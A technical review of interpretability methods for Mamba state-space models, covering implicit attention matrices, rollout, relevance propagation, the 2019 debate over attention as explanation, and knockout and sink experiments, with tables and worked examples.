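Abnar and Zuidema could treat attention weights as proportions because softmax makes them positive. Mamba's averaged matrices can have negative entries, and rollout multiplies them as they are, so two negative links in a row multiply to a positive one. This is correct arithmetic for a frozen linear system, but the result is no longer an amount of information, and paths of opposite sign can cancel in the final map.

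Ali and colleagues also used object outlines to test the step that sets negative values to zero in their class-specific maps. Pixel accuracy was 74.72 with negative values removed, 68.15 with signs kept and 69.82 with absolute values. On the ARC-Easy questions, where they added words in order of relevance, keeping the negative values lowered a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score from 0.915 to 0.756. Removing negative values improved the maps in these tests, but those values may still matter to the model.

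### The exact product

The frozen network does have an exact product across layers, if one keeps positions and channels together. Let r_j be the residual-stream vector at token j, with D channels. The layer first divides it by a number s_j that measures its size, then applies the input projection P, the full-layer matrices H (one per scan channel) and the output projection Q. With s_j frozen, the vector that token j adds at position i is K_{i,j} r_j, where

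K_{i,j} = Q · diag(H¹_{i,j}, H²_{i,j}, …) · P / s_j

Each K_{i,j} is a D × D table instead of a single number, and diag places the channels' entries on a diagonal. If K stands for all these tables of one layer together, the network from the embeddings to the last layer is

T = (I + K_Λ) ⋯ (I + K_2)(I + K_1)

This has the same form as rollout, but K includes the projections, the signs and the true size of each layer's output, so halving Q and doubling C leaves K unchanged. Multiplying the class token's row of T by the input vectors, then by the frozen final normalisation and the classifier's weights, gives one number per token. These numbers and the constants from biases add up to the class score. In the two-channel example, T passes token 1 to position 2 as (3, −2) and token 2 as (1, 1), and the classifier's subtraction gives the correct values, 5 and 0.

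For a 16-frame clip in the small VideoMamba, T would have about 1.5 trillion entries and take up 5.8 terabytes. Nobody has to build it, because one backward pass through the frozen network, followed by multiplication with the input, gives the contributions to a single score. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compute MambaLRP this way, except for their rules for the gate and the convolutions. Pitorro and Treviso's ALTI-Logit also keeps whole vectors when it traces contributions back through the layers.

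An explanation whose parts sum exactly to the class score is not always the best one. Trędowicz and colleagues compared the classifier's own weights, which reproduce the class score when the final normalisation is frozen, with READ's averaged gradient. The gradient omits 32% to 44% of the classifier's direction. With the rest of READ unchanged, using the gradient still gave better rankings of patches within frames, scoring 0.364 against 0.348 on Something-Something v2 and 0.433 against 0.396 on Kinetics-400.

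The product T also relies on the last premise, because every K holds the coefficients that one input produced. In the two-layer version of the three-token example, token 1 contributes 6.254 to the final 16.829. Setting token 1 to zero and running both layers again gives 7.883, a fall of 8.946. In the single layer, the fall equalled the contribution. With two layers, token 1 raises the value at position 3 before the second layer computes its step size there. Without token 1, that step size drops from 3.572 to 2.408, and the second layer writes token 3's own value less strongly. T counts the lost amount as part of token 3's contribution. A token's contribution across the whole network can therefore differ from counterfactual dependence even if the two agree within one layer.

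### Scores on Vision Mamba

In 2024, before MambaLRP, Ali and colleagues tested their maps on the small Vision Mamba and compared them with a vision transformer of similar size. The maps were raw weights averaged over layers, rollout, and the class-specific version. The team scored them with a perturbation test on ImageNet, which Zimerman and colleagues later used for the full-layer matrices. A lower score is better when the most relevant pixels are removed first, and a higher score is better when the least relevant are.

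| Map | Model | Most relevant first | Least relevant first | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 67.64 | 74.88 | 45.09 |
| Raw | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 59.69 | 77.25 | 36.94 |
| Rollout | Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 71.01 | 80.78 | 51.51 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 66.84 | 80.34 | 47.85 |
| Class-specific | Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 74.72 | 81.70 | 54.24 |
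| Class-specific | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 79.26 | 84.85 | 60.63 |

Multiplying the layers instead of averaging them improved Mamba's maps in every column except the first, where rollout did slightly worse than raw weights. For Mamba, the difference between the two perturbation columns is 16.8 for raw weights, 23.1 for rollout and 23.0 for the class-specific map, so adding gradients did not help by this measure. For the transformer, adding gradients raised the difference from 22.9 to 32.7. Averaging gradients and weights separately may partly explain why adding gradients did not help Mamba, but Ali and colleagues did not test that. They write only that the Mamba method may benefit from further adjustments.

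They also warn against using the table to rank the two architectures. Mamba's accuracy fell faster in both directions, which may mean it is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. They suggest blurring the patches instead, as Kakati and Puhan later did with VMamba.

Ali and colleagues published the paper at the ACL conference in 2025 with the same scores, apart from rounding. The new version adds a segmentation row for relevance propagation, which scores lower than the class-specific map on all three measures. It also adds a claim that Mamba beats the transformer with the class-specific method as well, but the table beside it contradicts this.

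A good perturbation score means that a map ranks pixels in a useful order, on average over many pictures. The score depends only on that order, so a map can score well even if its values are badly wrong. Masking also reruns the model with new coefficients, so an assumption about frozen weights can be false without changing the score much, and the score can be poor even when the assumption is true.

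Images make the test even easier, because the object is often in the middle. Trędowicz and colleagues included a control that always marks the centre of the frame and uses neither the model nor the class. In their test of patches within frames on Something-Something v2, it scored 0.101, against −0.031 for a random map and 0.451 for MambaLRP. The image tables of Ali and colleagues have no such control, so they don't show how much of rollout's score comes from objects being near the centre.

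The tests are more informative about a premise when only that premise changes. The comparison of scan-only and full-layer matrices comes close to isolating one premise, and its result favours covering the whole layer. The tables on merging channels and on negative values also isolate one choice each, but for images they measure agreement with object outlines, which a model need not follow. Ali and colleagues did not vary the weight of the identity matrix.

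## The dispute over attention as explanation

The dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output began in 2019, years before anyone derived such weights for Mamba. The first papers studied small text classifiers, most of which applied a single attention layer to the output of a recurrent network. The arguments rest on premises about attention weights, only some of which hold for Mamba's implicit matrices.

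### Comparing and swapping attention weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights faithfully explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

In their models, an encoder turned the words into vectors, an attention layer computed a softmax weight for each vector, and an output layer made a prediction from the weighted sum. The main encoder was an LSTM, a gated recurrent network. It read the text in both directions, so each vector could contain information about every word. For comparison, they used a simple encoder that processed each word separately.

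To test the first condition, they computed two scores for each word: the gradient of the output with respect to the word, and the leave-one-out score, which is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives the average τ for four of their datasets, with the two classes listed separately for classification tasks.

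| Dataset | Attention and gradient, LSTM | Attention and gradient, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.34 / 0.33 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 | 0.05 / 0.14 |
| Type of anemia, from hospital notes | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 | 0.42 / 0.44 |
| Questions about CNN news | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

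Gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed more with each other than with the LSTM's attention. Noise from irrelevant words could lower τ, but Jain and Wallace point out that this alone would not explain why the simple encoder did so much better. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) also found only a modest correlation for an LSTM and a higher one for a simple encoder.

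For the second condition, they kept the encoder's vectors fixed and changed the weights. In one negative film review, the attention layer gave a high weight to the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while keeping the prediction within 0.01 of its original value. The search found weights that highlighted "was" instead and left the prediction unchanged.

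"Attention is not Explanation" measured the difference between two sets of attention weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 0.69. For many texts, it found alternative weights whose divergence from the original weights was close to the maximum but which barely changed the prediction. The main exception was hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words decide the answer and changing the weights did change the prediction.

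Jain and Wallace conclude that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heat map that highlights either one is misleading. They concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the alternative weights, and that a prediction may have several plausible explanations.

### Erasing attention weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether the weights show the importance of the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever those vectors contain. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one and reran the classifier. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training. The models classified questions by topic or reviews by rating, with five or ten classes.

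They first compared erasing the highest weight with erasing a random one. In models with recurrent encoders and attention over sentences, erasing the highest weight changed the predicted class when erasing a random one did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither erasure changed it.

Serrano and Smith then erased attention weights in ranked order, highest first, until the predicted class changed. A better ranking needs fewer erasures. In ten of the 16 models with an encoder, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight needed fewer erasures than ranking by the weight itself for more than half of the documents. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, and the class changed after far fewer erasures than in models with one. They suggest that a recurrent encoder spreads the signal of a few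 informative words across the vectors of many others, and they conclude that attention weights are only a noisy predictor of importance.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted Jain and Wallace's correlation results but raised two objections to the swapped weights.

- **The weights do not stand alone.** A trained component computes them, and the rest of the model learned alongside it. Jain and Wallace detached the weights and chose new ones separately for each text, so they did not show that any model would produce them.
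- **One explanation does not exclude others.** A binary classifier reduces a film review of about 179 words to a single number, and many weightings give the same number. The model still used one particular weighting.

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran four tests on binary classification tasks with an LSTM encoder. In the first, they forced all attention weights to be equal and retrained the model. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news dataset and from 0.942 to 0.934 on another. They dropped both datasets, because the weights cannot explain much if the model does not need them. On a dataset of diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

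Next, they trained the same model eight times from different random starting points. The attention weights were stable across runs on the film-review sentences but varied widely on notes of patients without diabetes, so the very different alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found are less surprising for those notes.

The third test was a trained adversary, a single model that must imitate the original's predictions on every text while using different weights. For each text, its training objective was to minimise

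TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(α_a ‖ α_b)

Here a is the adversary, b is the original model, ŷ is a prediction and α is a set of weights. TVD measures the distance between the predictions, KL measures the divergence between the weights, and λ sets how much the divergence counts. On four datasets, the adversaries matched the original's F1 score, and their predictions differed from the original's by only 0.014 to 0.036. The divergence between the weights was 0.41 to 0.51. So alternative weights exist even under this stricter condition, though Wiegreffe and Pinter found that searching separately for each text makes them seem easier to find than they are.

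In the last test, they gave each set of attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its neighbours. They kept these weights fixed while training the network, except in one version that learned its own. The table gives the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
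| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM model's weights helped the simple network, while the adversary's usually harmed it. Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that trained attention captures something real about which words matter. The result is good evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, but it comes from a different network, so it doesn't show that the LSTM model relied on those words for a given prediction. The adversaries in this test also used a larger λ than most of the best imitators. The one for the diabetes notes had itself already lost accuracy, scoring 0.690.

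Later work found that adversaries are harder to train in some settings. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that adversarial training failed to produce different attention weights on question answering and sentence inference. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that models with alternative attention weights imitated the original predictions less accurately when the recurrent model also learned to predict masked words.

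### Faithfulness and plausibility

Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, made this distinction the basis for evaluating explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

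Jacovi and Goldberg also describe an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn when to trust the model and make better decisions, although every heat map would misrepresent how the model reached its answer. They therefore advise against using human judgements, human labels or users' performance to measure faithfulness. By this standard, the comparisons of Mamba maps with object outlines and word alignments measure plausibility, while the perturbation tests measure faithfulness.

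They found three assumptions behind existing tests of faithfulness:

- **Model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. An explanation method fails if it explains such models differently, which is the basis of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary.
- **Prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's test here.
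- **Linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Heat maps and erasure tests depend on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not necessarily endorse these assumptions. They expect every method to fail in some cases, because explanations simplify. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks or inputs, instead of declaring it faithful or unfaithful.

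### From recurrent encoders to transformers

The 2019 experiments did not settle the question for transformers. Jain and Wallace got similar results with the scoring formula that transformers use, but they applied it to an LSTM's vectors. Serrano and Smith noted that self-attention, in which one layer produces a new vector for every token, might behave differently.

The same difficulty arises inside a transformer, although it has no separate encoder, because each attention layer takes as input vectors that earlier layers have already mixed. Rollout was one response, and later methods combined attention weights with gradients or relevance scores.

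The same difficulty affects Mamba. In the first layer, the scan's input mixes only a few neighbouring tokens, as in the convolutional encoders that Serrano and Smith tested, but in later layers it can draw on every earlier token. Mamba's implicit matrix has the advantage of describing the recurrence itself, whereas the 2019 maps showed only the attention layer on top of the recurrent network.

### Agreement with gradients

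Jain and Wallace computed their gradients with the attention weights held fixed, to measure how the output responds to a slight change in a word under the same weights. Freezing Mamba's coefficients applies the same idea.

Jain and Wallace's comparison of attention weights with gradients was informative because they took the gradient with respect to the words, and so passed through the encoder. At the input to the attention layer, the two would agree automatically, because with the weights held fixed, the gradient with respect to a vector is proportional to that vector's weight. In Mamba, if a scan's coefficients are frozen, the derivative of its output with respect to an input is the corresponding entry of the implicit attention matrix, so agreement within one scan would show nothing about how the model uses its input.

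Leave-one-out avoids this shortcut because the model recomputes everything after the deletion. In the three-token example, the weights rank the tokens 3, 1, 2, but ranking them by how much the output changes when each input is set to zero gives 1, 3, 2. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is only 0.33, even though the matrix reproduces the output exactly and there is no encoder that could cause the mismatch. The rankings differ because the weights leave out selection.

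By contrast, disagreement with full gradients would be only weak evidence against a Mamba map. In masking tests by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, gradient × input sometimes did worse than a random ranking. Jain and Wallace themselves warned against treating gradients as ground truth.

### Swapping weights in Mamba

In the three-token example, an invented row such as (0.848, 0, 0) gives the same scan output, 2.543, as the real row. Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to this kind of freedom to choose weights, and their objection is stronger here because Mamba's weights depend on each other more tightly.

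Each row of a softmax attention matrix is computed from its own set of scores, so Jain and Wallace could change one distribution without changing any other. In Mamba, a single step size Δ_j sets both how strongly token j enters the state and how much of every earlier token remains. If the state is a single number, the weights on tokens 1 and 2 in row 3 must be a multiple of those in row 2. In the example, the row 3 weights (0.410, 0.186) are the row 2 weights (1.524, 0.693) multiplied by the decay, 0.269. No choice of Δ, B and C can swap the two weights in row 3 while leaving row 2 unchanged.

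A state with 16 numbers adds up 16 such patterns, which gives it more freedom, but in a long text far less than choosing every matrix entry independently would. The channels also constrain each other. Ali and colleagues point out that a layer's matrices differ from channel to channel only through A and Δ, because all channels share B and C. Changing B at one token to alter its weight in one channel therefore also alters its weight in the others.

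These constraints don't rule out alternatives for a single output. If the step sizes in the example change from (3.049, 0.693, 1.313) to (3.049, 0.824, 2.000), the third row becomes (0.181, 0.111, 2.000). The output is still 2.543, but token 3 now supplies 79% of it instead of 52%. However, the change also lowers the output at token 2 from 4.573 to 4.013, and later layers would receive that value.

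The fair test is Wiegreffe and Pinter's, applied to Mamba by training a second model to make the same predictions with different selection parameters. Neither Ali and colleagues nor Zimerman and colleagues ran it.

The closest existing tests are the transplants of Trędowicz and colleagues and the phonebook experiment. In both, changing the selection parameters greatly changed the model's output. Jain and Wallace often found that shuffling the attention weights of LSTM classifiers hardly changed the output, so Mamba models seem to depend more on their selection parameters than those classifiers did on their attention. The comparison is loose, since the video experiment changed many layers at once and the LSTM classifiers had only one to change.

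Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test also has to change, because Mamba has no uniform distribution to use as a baseline. The natural baseline is a layer with the same Δ, B and C for every token, as in S4. If a model with such layers does as well on a task, the way Mamba's matrix changes with the text explains little about Mamba's success on that task.

### Signs and sums

The 2019 tests compare attention weights using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is defined for probability distributions. The rows of an implicit attention map are not probability distributions, because their entries can be negative and need not sum to one. Taking absolute values and rescaling would make the calculation possible, but rows that differ only in sign would then count as identical.

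Serrano and Smith's rescaling breaks down for the same reason. Suppose B is −1 at token 1 in the example, so the third row is (−0.410, 0.186, 1.313) and sums to 1.090. Erasing token 1 raises the sum to 1.500. Scaling the row back to its old sum would cut token 3's weight from 1.313 to 0.954, so removing a negative term would shrink the remaining weights. If the original sum were zero, rescaling would set the whole row to zero. An erasure test on Mamba, such as knockout, therefore has to leave the other entries unchanged, even though the output may then have a size that later layers rarely received in training.

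### A matrix that the analyst builds

An attention layer computes its attention weights and then uses them, whereas Mamba computes the selection parameters Δ, B and C and a running state without ever forming the implicit attention matrix α. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend attention as explanation on the grounds that training shaped the weights together with the rest of the model. In Mamba, that defence applies to the selection parameters and only indirectly to α.

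The matrix is still an exact rewriting of the scan, but the analyst makes choices that the model does not determine, such as whether to include the gate, or whether to count Δ_j as part of the weight or the value. Zimerman and colleagues note that a linear approximation can put the token mixing of any architecture into the form Y = αX. They call a model an attention model only if α depends on the input. This dependence also limits the frozen reading.

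Jain and Wallace's alternative explanations were attention weights that the model had not used. In Mamba, the analyst instead chooses among several exact accounts of the same computation, such as the split by contributions and the split by changes in the state. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that one explanation need not exclude another, so these other accounts do not make the contribution account false. Their argument does not support the stronger claim that the map identifies the tokens responsible for the output.

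Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions give mixed results for Mamba:

- **Model assumption.** The change of units that leaves a network's function intact can still reverse the order of two patches in rollout. Rollout therefore fails this test without any trained adversary. One could say of an adversary that it reasons differently from the original, but these two networks carry out the same computation in different units. The contribution vectors of Pitorro and Treviso pass because they include the output projection.
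- **Prediction assumption.** Raising x_2 from 0 to 2 in the example changes the output only from 2.543 to 2.750, but the third row changes from (0.410, 0.186, 1.313) to (0.098, 0.572, 1.313). A strict reader would call the map unstable. In fact, it correctly records that token 2 erased most of token 1 and replaced it in the sum, so the assumption would penalise a map for being accurate.
- **Linearity assumption.** The selective scan violates this one directly, because each token's decay scales what earlier tokens contribute.

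Kakati and Puhan asked a new form of the 2019 question about a Mamba model, namely whether a mechanism's share predicts the effect of resetting it. The share did not predict this effect for selection. Like the 2019 results, this finding concerns large changes to internal quantities.

### The defence from practice

Zimerman and colleagues cite Jain and Wallace and accept that attention is not inherently explainable. They argue that methods for explaining transformers still rely heavily on attention matrices, so an equivalent matrix for Mamba, Griffin or RWKV lets researchers apply those methods to these models. They also note that researchers use attention maps for purposes that have little to do with explanation, such as supplying training signals for image segmentation, and adjust them to build domain knowledge into a model.

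This defence works when the maps are one part of an explanation method. The 2019 criticism concerns raw weights, and the better transformer methods combine these with gradients or relevance scores. The image results of Zimerman and colleagues are consistent with this, since their class-specific maps beat the raw full-layer weights in both directions of the masking test. A map used for segmentation or hints in a prompt only has to be useful for that task.

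Widespread use is not evidence of faithfulness, however, and faithfulness is necessary for some of the purposes they name, which include helping people examine bias, fairness and safety. Someone who checks a model for bias, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, needs to know whether the model used a particular word. The masking tests are the relevant evidence, but they measure rankings averaged over many inputs, whereas a bias check often concerns a single decision.

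### Comparing Mamba maps with human gaze

*Bridging Human and Model Attention* measures how closely explanations of image classifiers match the places where people look. The study compares a convolutional network, a vision transformer and Vision Mamba on three kinds of picture, each with eye-tracking data:

- **Birds.** Twenty-five people without training in ornithology compared two similar species and then had three seconds to classify a new photograph.
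- **Chest X-rays.** One radiologist read 1,083 images.
- **Faces.** Twenty observers looked freely at 120 pictures of happy, sad or neutral faces, with no task.

The Mamba maps came from MambaLRP, not from implicit attention matrices. The researchers set negative relevance to zero because human gaze has no equivalent of evidence against a class. They scaled each map and gaze record to sum to one and compared them using three measures, including linear correlation and the Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions.

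Vision Mamba matched human gaze well on the medical images but diverged from it on natural ones. Its maps could overlap almost completely with the gaze records yet have almost no linear correlation with them. This can happen when both maps are spread almost evenly over the image. Over four regions, for example, the shares (0.26, 0.24, 0.26, 0.24) and (0.26, 0.26, 0.24, 0.24) have a similarity above 0.999 and a correlation of zero. A high overlap score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model's map and the person's gaze emphasize the same details.

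The researchers call the gaze data "ground truth" and did not use it in training, so the maps were not fitted to it. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the comparison still measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. If a map and a gaze record disagree, the classifier may have relied on parts of the picture that people ignore, in which case a faithful map would also disagree with the gaze record, or the map may be wrong about the classifier. Agreement is equally ambiguous, since a map could highlight the bird's head while the classifier used the background. The gaze of novices looking at birds, or of people looking at faces without a task, also may not show what is needed to classify the picture.

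The study's description of MambaLRP also differs from the original method. The described version gives all the relevance at the gate to the scan's output, whereas Rezaei Jafari and colleagues split it evenly, which scored better in their tests. If the experiments used the described version, some of the mismatch with human gaze could come from its being less faithful. Masking the regions each map ranks highest, on the same pictures, would help separate errors in the maps from differences between the model and the viewers.

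## Removing entries of the matrix to test for causes

In knockout, researchers set chosen entries of an implicit attention matrix to zero while the model runs and measure how its answer changes. This can show whether a particular entry matters, which masking tests cannot do because they change the model's input. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, published at the ACL conference in 2025, applies knockout to Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, using a method adapted from one that Mor Geva and colleagues devised for transformers.

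### Cutting links in factual prompts

The prompts come from CounterFact, a dataset of facts that each consist of a subject, a relation and an attribute. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject is "Beats Music", the relation is "is owned by", and the model must supply the attribute, which is the owner. The researchers kept 672 prompts that all the models in their main comparison completed correctly.

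A model predicts the next word from the last token's vector, so the researchers cut links into the last token. They cut links from the subject, the relation, the first token and the last token itself, one source at a time. Each cut covered all channels in a window of nine consecutive layers. They moved this window through the network and recorded the relative change in the probability of the correct word.

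For Mamba-1, they used the matrix from Ali and colleagues. The usual Mamba-2 code never forms a matrix, so they rewrote the layer to build one. In both cases, the layer computes Δ, B and C from its unaltered input, and they remove entries from the matrix afterwards.

The paper presents the effects as curves, which support comparisons of shape better than of size:

| Link to the last token from | GPT-2 | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 |
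|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Drop in the late-middle layers | Same | Same |
| Relation | Large drop in early layers, fading later | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise |
| First token | Clear drop | Little effect | Little effect |
| Last token itself | Little effect | Drop in later layers, then a sharp rise | Little effect |

The subject result held for every model, including the Llama 3 and Mistral transformers added as a check. In the Mamba models, the sensitive band lay about 70% of the way through the network. The cuts degraded the smallest Mamba models much more than the others. Nine layers make up 37.5% of these models, and smaller windows made their curves look more like those of the larger models.

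The two Mambas differ most clearly in how the last token uses its own input. When the researchers cut that link in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct word rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. Cutting the link in the final layer alone was enough to cause the increase. The researchers call this surprising and leave it for future work.

One possible explanation is that the cut sharpens the model's whole distribution over words. The model already answered every prompt correctly, so the correct word had the highest probability before the cut. Suppose that probability is 0.4 and three other words have 0.2 each. Multiplying the scores that go into the softmax by five would raise the correct word's probability to 0.91 without adding any information about the fact. Running the same cut on prompts the model gets wrong would test this explanation, because sharpening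 should then raise the probability of the wrong word.

### Slow and fast channels

The researchers also cut links in only some of the channels. They grouped channels by how quickly their state fades, calling the slowest third context-dependent and the fastest third context-independent.

Cutting the subject's links in the slow channels had nearly the same effect as cutting them in all channels, while cutting them in the fast channels had little or no effect. The pattern held in smaller models too. For links from the relation, the first token and the last token, cutting the slow channels and cutting the fast channels had similar effects.

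Part of the result for the subject follows from the formula for the matrix. A channel that keeps half of its state at each step retains about 0.1% of it after ten tokens, while one that keeps 95% retains about 60%. In a fast channel, the entry between a distant subject and the last token is therefore already close to zero, so setting it to zero changes little. The experiment also shows that the slow channels' terms matter to the answer, but not that those channels store facts. The researchers describe this analysis as correlational.

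### What a cut leaves in place

Knockout measures only the causal effect on the model's output of removing token j's term from position i in the chosen layers, while those layers keep the coefficients they computed for that input. Within one layer, it removes exactly token j's contribution to position i.

In the three-token example, cutting entry (3, 2) does not change the output, although deleting token 2 would raise it by 1.230. A token that matters because it erases earlier tokens can therefore show no effect under knockout.

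Later layers recompute their coefficients after a cut. In the two-layer version of the example, cutting entry (3, 1) in the first layer alone lowers the final value by 6.92, from 16.829 to 9.905. If the second layer's coefficients were frozen, the value would fall by 5.62. The difference arises because the second layer computes a new step size from the smaller value it receives at position 3. Knockout therefore holds selection and the gate fixed in the layer with the cut but lets both change in the layers above.

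The convolution creates another gap. In "Beats Music is owned by", the scan positions for "is", "owned" and "by" can contain traces of "Music", and zeroing the subject's columns does not remove them. The knockout paper notes that Sharma and colleagues, in their 2024 study of factual recall in Mamba, considered such fine cuts difficult for this reason and instead blocked a token from all later positions. The knockout paper defends the simple cut because it reproduces the pattern known from transformers. This is good evidence that much of the subject's information passes through the cut entries, but it does not measure how much passes by other routes.

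Information can also travel in two steps, from the subject to a relation token and from there to the last token, so a small change after a cut does not show that the answer is independent of the token. A large drop does show that the link carried something the model needed. The knockout paper adds that the method does not reveal what information passes through a link and cannot explain the role of gates or convolutions.

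### Whether a heavy column marks a cause

Many transformers give the first token a large share of attention regardless of its content, a pattern called the attention sink. One explanation is that softmax weights must sum to one, so any surplus must still be assigned to some token. Mamba's matrix has no such constraint, yet *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat et al., 2026) reports a similar pattern in Falcon-Mamba-7B. In its maps, the first token's share of the weight grows with depth until it dominates the final layers.

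They measured this on 170 texts of 16 tokens each. In each layer, they sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels and, for each one, averaged the first column of the scan's matrix over its rows. They counted a channel as a sink if this average exceeded 0.3, and the layer's score was the share of channels that were sinks.

Nguyen and colleagues adapted this measure from transformers, where every weight lies between 0 and 1. Mamba's entries have no fixed scale, so a threshold of 0.3 means little. In the three-token example the column averages are 1.661, 0.440 and 1.313, so all three tokens would count as sinks. Comparing token positions is more informative than applying the threshold, and in that comparison the first token did have the highest score. For the maps, they passed the entries through a softmax, which the model does not do.

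Their explanation is a theory of very deep Mamba models that keeps only the scan, the normalisation and the skip path, and treats the token vectors as points moving over a sphere. They prove that, under certain conditions, nearly every starting configuration ends with all later tokens pointing in the same direction as the first token or in the opposite direction. The conditions include one step size and decay rate shared by all channels, and parameters that stay the same at every depth or settle quickly to fixed values.

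This result concerns the directions of vectors and does not by itself predict a heavy first column. If every token had converged to the same vector, the weights in a row would differ only in how many decays they include. The first token's weight includes the most decays, so it would be the smallest in every row. The concentration on the first token in Falcon-Mamba could instead come from later tokens with step sizes close to zero, which would write little and erase little, but this needs a separate test.

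*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* included Falcon-Mamba and found none of the dependence on the first token that GPT-2 showed. This is compatible with the large weights on the first token in the same model, because a large weight can multiply a small input, and later layers may not use the result. The weight and knockout experiments also used different texts. Knockout cut only the links into the last token, so the first token may still matter to other positions.

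Faint entries can matter as well. In MambaVision, a hybrid image model, most of the implicit matrix's weight lies near the diagonal. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* fixed Δ, B and C at average values, which turns each scan into a convolution with one weight for each distance. Dropping all weights beyond the first 32 positions lowered the frozen model's accuracy by 1.4 to 1.6 percentage points. A reader of the heat map would probably have dismissed those distant weights. The test does not measure how much they matter when selection is active.

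A map can still be used to choose what to remove. Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, reduced each layer's implicit matrices to one weight per token and used the weights to combine the layer's hidden states into a single vector. They picked the components of that vector that varied most between texts, set them to zero and kept those whose removal hurt next-word prediction. In the 130-million-parameter Mamba, this procedure kept 668 of 768 components, so it narrowed the search very little.

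Mohan and colleagues say the token weights measure how strongly each token contributes, but the printed formula averages over the inputs to each output, which measures how much a token receives. In the three-token example, this formula ranks token 2 above token 3, while averaging over columns reverses the order. Multiplying the chosen components by 2 or 5 improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. This result supports the relevance of the components more than it supports the map used to choose them.

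### The state sink in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, tested a related concentration, the state sink, by removing it. They define it by the step size Δ instead of the implicit matrix. In Mamba language models, Δ tends to be large at boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker that opens a text.

Mamba-2 groups its channels into heads, and the channels in each head share one step size. Jiang and Zhang used 30 Wikipedia documents to find heads whose step-size signal rose at the opening marker and at no other class of token they checked. They then chose a second set, the heads with the highest activation. In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, each set had 254 heads, about 5% of the total, and only 13 heads were in both.

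They silenced each set in all layers and measured the loss, or prediction error, on the first eight tokens after the opening marker and on line breaks. The loss is in nats, and an increase of one nat divides the probability of the correct token by about 2.7. The table shows how much more the loss increased than when they silenced random sets of the same size, with 30 random sets per comparison.

| Model and target | Specialists | Second set | Specialists without shared heads | Second set without shared heads |
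|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, text start | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, text start | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, removing the second set did at least as much damage as removing the specialists. The shared heads matter, but they do not account for the whole effect, because in every row removing only the unshared heads of at least one set still did harm. Anyone who had tested only the specialists would have found a real effect and could have mistaken them for the whole mechanism. Jiang and Zhang conclude that a single probe finds "a circuit, not the circuit". They recommend choosing a second set by a different method and then removing the parts the two sets do not share.

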